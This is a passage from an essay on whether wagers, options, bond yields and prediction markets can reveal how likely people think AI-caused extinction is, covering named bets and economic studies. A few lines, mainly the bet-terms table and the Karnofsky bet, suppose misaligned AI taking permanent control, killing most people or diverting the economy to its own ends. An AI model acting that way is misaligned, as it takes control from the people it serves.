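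Hanson's objection also points to a weakness in the break-even formula, which compares the bet with doing nothing, even though Alice usually has another option. If she can borrow $100 from a bank at 3%, she would have to repay $134 after ten years, compared with $200 to Bob. She would repay neither if the world ended first. The bank loan is therefore better for her unless she is certain of doom, so she should turn Bob down even if she is 95% sure of it.

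Bob's credence can also be irrelevant to which side he takes. Suppose he is 90% sure of doom but has $100 in a ten-year bond at 3% that he doesn't plan to touch. Both the bond and Alice's promise will be useless to him after doom. If the world survives, the bond will pay $134 and Alice will pay $200. If he trusts her, he should sell the bond and take the optimist's side. His pessimism would matter only if it made him want to spend the $100 now instead of saving it.

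### Why Colbourn didn't just borrow the money

Some readers of Grilo's announcement made Hanson's point about Colbourn. One commenter called the bet a bad one for Colbourn because he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. The commenter argued that such a bet should be priced like a four-year personal loan.

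Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him, that he wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and that PauseAI needed the money early.

The first reply is only partly convincing, because Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency and already had one such loan. He was paying about 10% interest, worried that the rate might rise above 15%, and ran some risk of losing his collateral. At 10%, a loan of €10,000 would have grown to about €14,200 by January 2028, and at 15% to about €16,700. Both are well below €20,000, even before the inflation adjustment. The bet required no collateral, which had some value to him because he feared a crash in cryptocurrency prices.

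Colbourn's argument about the value of early money explains why he wanted €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024, but a loan would have provided it just as early. The main reason to prefer the bet was therefore publicity, which Colbourn said was his major motivation. One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to make bets that lose money in expectation and present them as statements of belief when they hope to get attention in return. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, since he thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay.

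He may well have been right about that and still have paid several thousand euros more than he needed to. The extra money shows that he badly wanted people to worry about AI, but someone who put the chance of doom at 10% could want that just as much.

Caplan uses the loan objection to accuse pessimists of not taking their own view seriously. He says that if they did, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. A reader of Garett Jones's 2012 post on Econlib had raised a similar point about survivalists. The reader thought they should buy remote land with a large balloon mortgage, on which the borrower pays only interest until the whole sum falls due at the end, and found it odd that they weren't deep in debt.

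I don't think the accusation works as well as Caplan assumes, and a small example shows why. 

Suppose someone has $50,000 to spend this year and will have the same in a later year, if there is one, and each doubling of their spending makes them happier by the same amount. They can borrow money now if they promise to repay double. If they think doom is 60% likely, they should borrow only about $3,600, because extra spending now brings less and less pleasure and a large debt would hurt if they survived. At 90%, they should borrow about $18,000, which is still less than the most they could borrow. Many pessimists would also rather spend money on preventing doom, and some say that modest sums wouldn't help them do it.

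Still, if someone claims to be 95% sure of doom within a few years, can borrow cheaply and has a use for the money, they should have some debt. If they have none, that is weak evidence that they are less sure than they claim.

### What a dollar is worth after doom

Economists and statisticians have known for decades that bets can't measure beliefs when the value of money depends on the outcome. They call this *state-dependent utility*. Suppose that a dollar after doom is worth *m* times as much to someone as a dollar after survival. An onlooker who assumes that all dollars are equal will infer a credence *q* from the odds they accept, where

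*q* / (1 − *q*) = *m* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds depend only on the product of *m* and the true odds of doom, so the onlooker can't work out either one separately. The table shows what the onlooker would infer from an ordinary bet, settled after the deadline, with three people whose true credences differ widely.

| Value of a dollar after doom (*m*) | True credence 5% | True credence 60% | True credence 95% |
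|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 13% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is extinction, where a naive onlooker will conclude that all three people think doom impossible.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) uses a version of the standard example in this literature, in which a man is paralyzed and may recover. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may enjoy money more if he is well. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her then, her indifference means she puts his chances at only 82%.

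The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability infers beliefs from choices between bets. Savage agreed that it was serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a case very close to doom. A man's wife faces an operation that he thinks has a 50% chance of killing her, and if she dies, nothing money can buy will matter to him. He will therefore bet as if her death had a probability of zero. An observer could wrongly conclude that he thinks her death is impossible, and nothing in his choices would reveal the mistake, because they satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The observer can't distinguish an event the man thinks is impossible from one after which he wouldn't care about money.

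Kadane and Winkler had made a similar point about expert forecasts in 1988. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (2012), a reprint of their paper, examines three ways of paying experts to state honest probabilities: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. All three work if the expert values every extra dollar equally. If the expert doesn't, lotteries still work as long as the expert has no other stake in the event, and the other two work only as the payments shrink toward zero. If the expert values extra dollars unequally and also has a stake in the event, all three can give the wrong answer. Everyone has a stake in human extinction, so no expert on it could meet the no-stake condition.

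### Attempts to get around the problem

Karni and Schmeidler show in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that if utility depends on the event, more than one set of probabilities fits the same choices. They then offer an economic reason for picking one of them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed in 1990 to let people compare a prize in one outcome with a prize in another. This would reveal *m*, but the answers have to be hypothetical because nobody can choose between $100 after doom and $100 after survival.

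Tsakas summarizes another method, which Karni suggested in 1999. Its estimate of a person's beliefs becomes more accurate as the payments grow, because enough money eventually outweighs whatever else the person cares about. Tsakas objects that the method is expensive. It has a worse problem for bets on extinction, because the winner would be dead and no payment would be worth anything to them.

Tsakas's own solution is to infer the wife's belief about her husband's recovery from her bets on something else. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the paralyzed man gets a promising drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he got, so she can bet honestly on that. Say she thinks there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The overall chance is 50%, and 80% and 40% average to 50% only if recovery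 has a weight of 25%, so that must be her credence that he will recover, before she learns how the coin fell.

With doom, only half of this works, because nobody can reward an honest answer about a world in which everyone is dead. But the other half would still give a lower bound on a pessimist's credence in doom. Suppose a secret coin toss decided whether governments put some safety measure into effect, though they are unlikely to run such an experiment. A pessimist bets on the toss, with payment only if humanity survives, and gives an 80% chance that the measure is in effect given survival. The measure has a 50% chance overall, so she can give survival at most a 62.5% chance (0.5/0.8), and her credence in doom must be at least 37.5%.

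Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence of what people prefer beyond their observed choices. A later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019), disputes the common view that the problem is solvable only when people can influence the outcome. One could ask pessimists what odds they would accept if money kept its value after doom, but they would have no money at stake when answering, and betting was meant to avoid relying on such answers.

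### When a prepaid bet sets a floor

In a prepaid bet, the pessimist compares a dollar today with a dollar on the due date if the world survives, so the value of money after doom doesn't matter. If she values today's dollar *v* times as much as the later one, she gains when *p* is above 1 − *v*/*k*. The break-even formula assumes that *v* is (1 + *r*)ᵀ, but it can be much higher. Colbourn thought that a euro for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than two in 2028, so for him *v* was above 2 and the bet was worth taking whatever the chance of doom. He probably wouldn't have valued PauseAI so highly, though, if he had thought that chance was tiny. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich by 2030 might also value a dollar today at more than two dollars then, and could take the pessimist's side out of optimism alone.

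A larger premium would make the bet more informative. If the pessimist in a bet as long as Grilo and Colbourn's promised to repay ten times what she received, her break-even probability would be 88% at a real interest rate of 5% and 86% at 10%. Yudkowsky's 2008 bet, in which he took $10 and may have to pay $1,000, comes closest to this. If the payment fell due after twenty years, he would gain only if he thought the chance of having to pay was below 2.7%, assuming his money earned 5%, or below 1.5% if it earned 2%. Since he pays only if the world survives a misaligned superintelligence, this would be a strong claim if $10 were enough to make him think hard about it.

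Accepting such terms implies a minimum for the pessimist's credence in doom if she intends to repay, can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere, and isn't paying for publicity or an urgent use of the money. Colbourn's bet with Grilo seems to meet the first condition but doesn't meet the other two. Refusing such terms doesn't imply a maximum, because a pessimist who can borrow at 10% should turn down any offer that requires her to repay, after 3.67 years, more than about 1.4 times what she received, even if she is almost certain she won't live to repay it.

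## Betting through financial markets and policy outcomes

A prepaid bet needs a willing opponent and a trustworthy pessimist, and it relies on a contract that a court may refuse to enforce. Tyler Cowen thinks pessimists can avoid these requirements by betting through the stock market, an argument he made as early as 2024. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, published on Marginal Revolution in August 2026, he tells pessimists to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options and keep the rest of their money in shares.

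A *put option* is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. It is *out of the money* when the strike is below the current market price, so using it today would lose money. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a strike of 70 costs 1. If the index falls to 50, the owner can buy at 50, sell at 70 and collect 20. If the index ends the year above 70, she gets nothing. At these hypothetical but fairly realistic prices, $10,000 of puts would pay $200,000 if the market halved.

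Cowen thinks AI pessimists could profit from buying puts because many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great worry and catastrophe in which they could cash in long before extinction. They wouldn't have to borrow, and if nothing happened, they could think of the cost as insurance they didn't need. Few if any of them buy puts, so he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to be all that bad.

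He doesn't count the AI shares that many pessimists own as evidence of their views, because someone who buys shares can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. In his view, only short positions, which gain when prices fall, show what a person believes.

### Why pessimists tend to buy shares

The journalist Tom Chivers, whose reply Cowen quotes, said that in his median forecast AI gives the economy an enormous boost, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also sees a real risk that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

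Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money *call options* on index funds, which pay off if the market rises steeply. They think AI will transform the economy and that this might kill everyone. An investor can bet on the transformation whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%. For an investor, the opposing view is that AI is a bubble.

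Yglesias finds it slightly embarrassing for the pessimists that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI. A fund full of Nvidia shares is evidence that its owner expects powerful AI, but not that the owner expects it to cause a disaster, because someone who expects that AI to cure cancer would own the same fund.

Cowen is right that holding an ordinary index fund takes little conviction, but a concentrated bet on AI takes more. He noted in August 2026 that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund built around AI, had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July. A pessimist who put most of her savings into such a fund would be staking far more on her view of AI than one who spent $5,000 on puts.

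### When the put pays and when the money is useful

Whether Cowen or Chivers is right depends on what happens before doom. The table compares $10,000 of the puts described above with $10,000 of calls that have a strike of 130 and also cost 1 each. It shows what each position would pay in the year the market makes its big move. Survival has two rows because the market can crash even if humanity survives.

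| Path | Puts pay | Calls pay | When the winner can use the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom (index up 60%), then sudden doom | $0 | $300,000 | During the boom |
| Visible crisis (index down 50%), then doom | $200,000 | $0 | Between the crisis and doom |
| Survival with steady growth (index up 8%) | $0 | $0 | There are no winnings |
| Survival after a crash (index down 50%) | $200,000 | $0 | For the rest of her life |

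On Chivers's path, the calls make money while there is still time to spend it, and the puts never pay. On Cowen's path, the puts pay, but the winner may have only a few months to enjoy the money or spend it on preventing extinction. The puts are most useful in the last row, where the pessimist was wrong about extinction.

Ignoring interest, a one-year put that costs 1 and pays 20 in a crash is worth buying if the chance of a crash that year is above 5%. Suppose a pessimist gives doom a 60% chance within ten years. If she thinks 90% of the paths to doom include a crash of this size, the chance of one is 54% over the decade, or about 7.5% a year, and she should buy. If she thinks only 25% of them do, the chance is 15% over the decade, or about 1.6% a year, and she shouldn't buy unless she also fears crashes unrelated to doom. Since her credence in doom is 60% in both cases, failing to buy puts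 is much stronger evidence about the path she expects than about how likely she thinks doom is.

Buying puts on AI stocks also proves little about whether someone expects AI doom. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* reports that when AI stocks fell and borrowing costs rose, investors turned to puts and to credit-default swaps, which pay if a borrower defaults. They were protecting their gains against an ordinary bust. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped and harmless has as good a reason to buy a put as someone who thinks the market will crash before AI kills everyone.

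The put can also pay nothing when a crisis does come. If the index starts at 100, rises 60% and then halves within the same year, it ends at 80, and a put with a strike of 70 pays nothing. The same can happen in a slower decline. If the market falls 25% in each of two years and the pessimist buys a new put each January with a strike 30% below the current price, she collects nothing while shares lose 44% of their value.

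Cowen thinks people exaggerate such difficulties. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he answers objections that the podcaster Rob Wiblin collected from the blog's comments. One was that nobody knows which stocks to bet against. Choosing individual companies is indeed hard. In a Kent Clark Center poll, *A New Kind of AI Worry*, 61% of economists, weighted by confidence, were uncertain whether an AI productivity boom would lower the stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees. But Cowen replies that if the choice of stocks matters, the worry isn't about a systemic catastrophe, and that a put on the whole index avoids the choice. To the objection that nobody knows when the crisis will come, he replies that a buyer doesn't need a ten-year contract and should buy some puts anyway if the evidence of trouble is growing.

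### Would the market see it coming?

Someone on Twitter told Cowen that there would be no crisis to profit from, because AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that the person making this argument was already worried. He thinks that if the problems multiply and become more public, for example through cyberattacks, other people, including investors, will notice too. He asks why the pessimist holds the view so strongly if the coming evidence won't persuade anyone else, and how the pessimist can know about doom now if it will be sudden and hidden.

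This objection is strong against a pessimist who claims to see signs that everyone else will keep missing, but weaker against one whose argument is theoretical. MIRI's case rests mainly on what a superintelligence would want and be able to do, and someone can find that case convincing without expecting a dramatic warning. People may also see the same warning and disagree about what it means, as Soares and LeCun did after the Hugging Face attack.

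Even if investors came to fear extinction, share prices might not fall. A common rule of thumb is to value a share at its next yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect for dividends. If they require 7% and expect growth of 3%, the gap is 4% and the share is worth 25 times its dividend. If they now see a 5% yearly chance that everyone dies, they will require about 12%. The gap widens to 9%, the share falls to 11 times its dividend, and the put pays off. But if the same news about AI also makes them expect dividends to grow by 8%, the gap is 4% again and the price doesn't move.

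Fear of AI can move the market temporarily. In February 2026, a blog post by Citrini Research described a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% and sets off a financial crisis by 2028. The post briefly shook Wall Street, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Cowen dismissed it as bad macroeconomics, but the episode supports his claim that investors react to AI worries before a disaster. However, the worry was about jobs and spending, which affect profits in a scenario where shareholders survive to collect them.

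Cowen also replies that people who expect sudden doom could buy the puts with savings and die without having consumed any less than they otherwise would have. That is true of money they would never have spent. But many pessimists would rather give $10,000 a year to people trying to prevent doom, so for them the puts have a real cost.

### Nuclear war and borrowing

Another answer to Cowen is to compare AI pessimists with people who feared nuclear war. Someone in the 1960s could have thought a nuclear war quite likely, marched against the bomb, and kept paying into a pension. Few would call that person a hypocrite. A put option would have been useless in a nuclear war because there would have been no time to cash it in, and the pension was a sensible plan in case war never came. People regularly prepare for the futures in which preparation helps, even if they think other futures more likely.

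The comparison works well for someone who gives doom a 20% chance over several decades, but less well for someone who gives it 95% within five years, because that person has little reason to save for a retirement they don't expect to reach. Soares acted on his forecast by ceasing to save for retirement, without buying a put, and Cowen's test is too narrow to capture that.

Caplan applies a similar test when he complains that pessimists don't borrow massively. But a sincere pessimist may have good reason to borrow little when loans are expensive, and most people can't get large loans without collateral. The test works better for a whole economy than for one person. If everyone expected doom, nearly everyone would want to borrow more or save less, and lenders could charge higher interest.

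### What interest rates should show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use real interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. They consider AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that drives humanity extinct. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or to be dead, so either expectation should raise the real interest rate.

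The reasoning follows from a standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, to which one can add a risk of extinction:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a *γ* of 1 and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to 40% over ten years, raises the rate to 8%. Increasing growth to 30% instead raises it to 31%.

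To check whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, Chow and his coauthors used inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose yields measure real rates directly. They also estimated real rates for 89 countries using about 30 years of professional inflation forecasts. In both datasets, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. For the link between extinction risk and real rates, they relied on earlier research into how people save when they face a higher risk of death.

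When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong about it. A pessimist who believes the market is wrong could bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at maturity rose from 2% to 5%, its price would fall by 58%. This bet can pay off without a crash or a catastrophe if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings.

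This trade is still a poor bet on doom, because someone who expects AI to make everyone rich should make exactly the same one. The pessimist and the optimist would both be betting against people who expect AI to have little effect. Chow and his coauthors consider share prices even harder to interpret, because a boom and a fear of extinction push them in different directions.

Economists have also questioned whether interest rates must rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. People may want to spend now if AI will mostly give them more of what they already have, but they may prefer to save if it promises new goods they will want to buy later, such as a treatment for aging.

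Caleb Maresca of New York University gives a different reason in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, because the households that set the price of safe bonds don't gain from the boom. If AI enriches people who own risky assets and leaves everyone else expecting to consume less, those others will want to save, which pushes rates down.

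### How bond yields have moved

To see how bond investors respond to news about AI, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (July 2026 version), track US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the formula above is right and investors take transformative AI seriously, good news about AI progress should push yields up.

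Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. That is a large drop for such a heavily traded market, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the movements with those around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, movements as large as the real ones would occur about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

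On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the release dates and further away around the other 13. Yields showed a clear fall only around the 17 dates when the forecast moved closer. Dropping any one date made little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. That sensitivity is a real weakness, given that there were so few releases and many of them were weeks apart in 2025.

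Under the simplest model, the fall in yields after the average release implies that expected consumption growth fell by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or that the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be strange if faster AI progress made investors think both less likely, so other explanations are worth considering, including Maresca's model. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, offers another reason yields might fall on good news about growth. As Andrews and Farboodi summarize Kung's explanation, a boom would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a further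 complication, because it reports that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changes in the perceived chance of extinction or abundance could explain how bond prices moved around AI model releases. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds are both worth nothing to their owners if everyone is dead. If investors become more afraid of extinction, an ordinary and an inflation-linked bond due on the same day should fall in price by the same proportion, leaving the ratio between their prices unchanged. The ratio changed for longer maturities, so the perceived chance of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation. Investors may, for example, have begun to expect lower inflation.

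Comparing the prices of two assets cannot show how likely traders think AI doom is. The value of money depends on which future occurs, and the assets' relative price depends only on the futures in which money is still worth having.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an earlier version that covered only AI releases from 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors do take the possibility seriously, since AI releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Their evidence supports that modest claim, but it doesn't show whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

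Corporate spending gives a clearer signal about growth. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. The companies are betting heavily on a boom, which Chivers and many other pessimists also expect.

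### Betting on protective policies

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen suggested that pessimists bet that policies that would make survival more likely will be adopted, such as a federal moratorium on data centers, an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI, or a federal AI safety law. A pessimist who makes this bet wins money if the policy is adopted, when she expects to live long enough to use it, and loses money if the policy fails, when she expects to die soon.

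Suppose that everyone, including Alice, gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing. She thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 20% chance if it doesn't, or 26% overall. A prediction market contract pays $1 if the moratorium passes. By her estimate, there is an 8% chance that the contract pays and she survives, while a dollar in savings has a 26% chance of being useful to her. She therefore gains by moving savings into the contract at any price below 8/26 of a dollar, or about 31 cents, even though other traders value it at 10 cents.

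Alice can trade with anyone who has a view on whether Congress will act, so she doesn't need to find an optimist who will bet with her on doom. The exchange holds the stakes, so nobody has to trust her to pay. But the bet only makes sense for money she would otherwise have saved. If she would have spent it this year, an 8% chance of a usable dollar is worth at most 8 cents to her, so she shouldn't buy the contract at 10 cents.

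The bet can also reveal something about Alice's credence in doom. If she gives the moratorium a 10% chance and still pays 30 cents purely as an investment, she must think that passing it would at least triple her overall chance of survival. Since no chance can exceed 100%, she must put survival at a third or less and doom at two thirds or more. The hidden coin toss in Tsakas's method would rely on the same reasoning, but everyone knows the odds of a coin toss, while an onlooker has to take Alice's word for the 10%. If she secretly thinks the moratorium has a 35% chance, paying 30 cents shows nothing about her credence in doom.

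One person who discussed the proposal with Lermen doubted that pessimists could tell which side to take. They argued that extra money does little to reduce the risk if excellent policies pass, because humanity is then safe, or if nothing comes close to passing, because humanity is then doomed. Money might matter most when a decent policy passes or narrowly fails and there is more work to do. A pessimist who wants to fund that work might even prefer to bet against a policy, so that she has more to spend if it fails. Lermen replied that he was thinking of what bettors could buy for themselves. That removes much of the difficulty, though money could matter less even to a selfish winner if good policy led to safe superintelligence and nearly everything became cheap.

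A second critic worried about incentives. By staking $100 on a moratorium, Alice gives herself a reason to help it pass, but she also offers $100 to anyone who bets against it and blocks it. Her $100 won't matter to AI companies, which have billions of dollars at stake in such a law. The danger would be greater in a large market on a decision that a few officials could change. Alice also can't give the money to the campaign for the moratorium, where it might do more good, until the contract settles.

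The bet could also make the market less reliable as a source of forecasts. If enough pessimists reason like Alice, they will push the price from 10 cents toward 31, and at 31 cents anyone who reads the price as a probability will think the moratorium about three times as likely as any of the traders do. People who care only about profit would sell to them and pull the price back down, so the size of the error depends on how much money each group brings. Pessimists get the best terms when there are too few of them to move the price, but then onlookers can't learn from the price how many people expect doom.

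## Writing terms for doom and for alignment difficulty

Two people who bet directly on doom have to write their own settlement rules, whereas an exchange writes the rules for a prediction market contract, such as one on a data-center moratorium. The bettors have to turn a vague claim into an event that a third party could check, which forecasters call *operationalization*.

The existing prepaid bets define survival in three different ways. If life goes on as usual, the pessimist has to pay under all three, and the definitions give different results only in stranger futures.

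| What happens before the deadline | Humans on the surface (Caplan–Yudkowsky) | Colbourn or an heir alive (Grilo–Colbourn) | Over a billion alive (bruce–Colbourn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes permanent control and leaves everyone alive | Optimist wins | Optimist wins | Optimist wins |
| AI kills 90% of people | Optimist wins | Depends on who survives | Pessimist wins |
| A virus kills everyone, and AI had nothing to do with it | Optimist wins on paper | Pessimist wins | Pessimist wins |
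| Everyone happily moves their mind into a computer | Optimist probably wins | Unclear | Pessimist wins |

The outcome in the top row is doom by the usual definition, yet the optimist wins all three bets. Someone who expects AI to take over and keep humanity comfortable would therefore expect to lose by taking the pessimist's side. The bettors probably settled for counting living people because that is much easier than deciding who controls the future.

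Yudkowsky's own standard for a good outcome is far stricter. He set it out in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market he created on Manifold, a website where people trade on future events, mostly with play money. The market counts an outcome as okay only if existing people don't die or meet some other awful fate, and the future has at least 20% of the value of the best one attainable. If an AI gave humanity the solar system to enjoy forever but filled every other galaxy with something worthless, most people would call that a very good outcome. It would not be okay by Yudkowsky's standard, but he would still lose his bet with Caplan and owe him $200.

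In the second row, about 800 million people survive, so with a threshold of a billion, the pessimist can win while people are still alive to settle the bet. Under the surface definition, Yudkowsky has to pay even if only one village is left. Manifold also has a market on extinction by 2030 that would resolve to no if a single human survived anywhere in the universe. Its definition of human includes anyone who descends by live births from people alive around the year 2000, or who could have children with them, and excludes AIs and emulated minds.

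The inclusion of heirs in Grilo's terms addresses a different problem. Joshua Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is really a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be dead by then. Because the terms cover heirs, Colbourn's death in a car accident would not cancel the debt.

Only the Caplan–Yudkowsky terms mention a cause. If the terms leave it out, the parties don't have to prove what killed everyone, and the omission makes little difference over a few years if AI is the only likely cause of extinction. The cause matters much more in bets on milder events, such as recessions and wars, because these often happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

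### Betting on growth instead

Economic output is a popular stand-in for AI's effects because government statisticians already measure it. On August 14, 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet in a post on X, and within two days five people had agreed to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Output per person normally grows by about 2% a year.

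The side betting on fast growth risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so its break-even probability is $60,000 divided by $300,000, or 20%. Nobody pays in advance, so interest rates don't distort this figure as they do in a prepaid bet, but the value of money still does. If an economic explosion makes everyone much richer, a dollar may be worth only half as much to the winners as it would have been without one, which raises the break-even probability to 33%. If a quarter of the fast-growth futures also end in doom before anyone can collect, it rises to 40%.

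MacAskill's own credence may be lower than 20%. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. If MacAskill thinks such a donation would do twice as much good during an economic explosion, he should take the bet at any credence above 11%.

Most of the drafting went into the data rules. The bettors named a series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and chose to compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier. If output per person falls from 100 to 87 in a deep recession and is back at 101 a year later, it has grown by 16% in a year but is only 1% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side doesn't win.

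Another clause counts only human beings in the population. Without it, if official statistics included a billion AIs, output per person could fall by about half even if American output doubled. The first qualifying figure normally settles the bet at once, but if growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't count. If the BEA abandons the series, or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide.

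The bettors will pick that arbiter only when they need one. This avoids naming someone who might be dead or discredited by 2033, but they may find it hard to agree on a judge once they are in a dispute. They also have no escrow, so only Ho's reputation secures the $200,000 plus inflation that he could owe.

These terms are unusually good, but like buying Nvidia shares, the bet tests whether AI will be powerful rather than whether it will be safe. If doom came without a boom first, the BEA would never publish a qualifying figure.

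### When the stand-in misses

The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay roughly normal until February 2029. The economist Arnold Kling notes in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer wins only if all his conditions hold. One condition is that no occupational category loses half its jobs. Kling warns that some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, and deBoer would then lose.

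Other readers thought deBoer had made the bet too easy for himself to win by setting the unemployment limit at 18%. He replied to Kling that the rate had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to choose thresholds that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't cross.

A stand-in can also miss the event a bettor expects. Remmelt and Marcus's 2025 bet on an AI market crash required revenues to collapse at two of three companies. But Remmelt thinks a crash would most plausibly hit investment and leave subscription revenues mostly intact. In that case, Nvidia's sales could collapse while OpenAI and Anthropic stayed above their thresholds, and he would lose the bet despite being right about the crash. His opponent put Remmelt's chance of winning at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse from fraud or internal turmoil rather than from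 a market crash.

Fox suggested betting on milestones, such as the budgets of groups like MIRI or whether a national legislature would discuss an intelligence explosion. Public records could easily settle these bets, but the outcomes would show how much attention the pessimists' ideas were getting, which is only loosely related to whether the ideas are true.

### Judges and void clauses

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relies on a person instead of a data series. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky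 breaks even if he has a 16.7% chance of winning. Quadrupling output in twenty years would take growth of about 7.2% a year.

The terms refer to output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan decides what that means. He has promised to count strange production that official figures might leave out, such as autonomous AIs building things in outer space. Karnofsky gives the example of misaligned AIs that make huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes and neither help nor attack people. In that case, Karnofsky would win under the "feast" condition even though humanity had lost control of most of the economy and gained nothing from it.

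The terms don't require AI to be the cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

Caplan admits that he is both a party to the bet and its judge. Karnofsky has some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it even *plausible* that output crossed a threshold, and because a biased ruling would damage the betting record that Caplan is proud of. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, no one has to pay, but one of three substitutes named by Caplan will still declare a winner.

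Robin Hanson and Fox bet on whether the first AGI to dominate humans will be based on emulations of human brains. Hanson wins if it is, and Fox wins if it isn't. They will judge the bet when human-level machines first routinely control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a broad American stock fund at the time of the bet is worth by then. That stake would keep up with a booming stock market, while the stakes in the other two bets only keep up with inflation.

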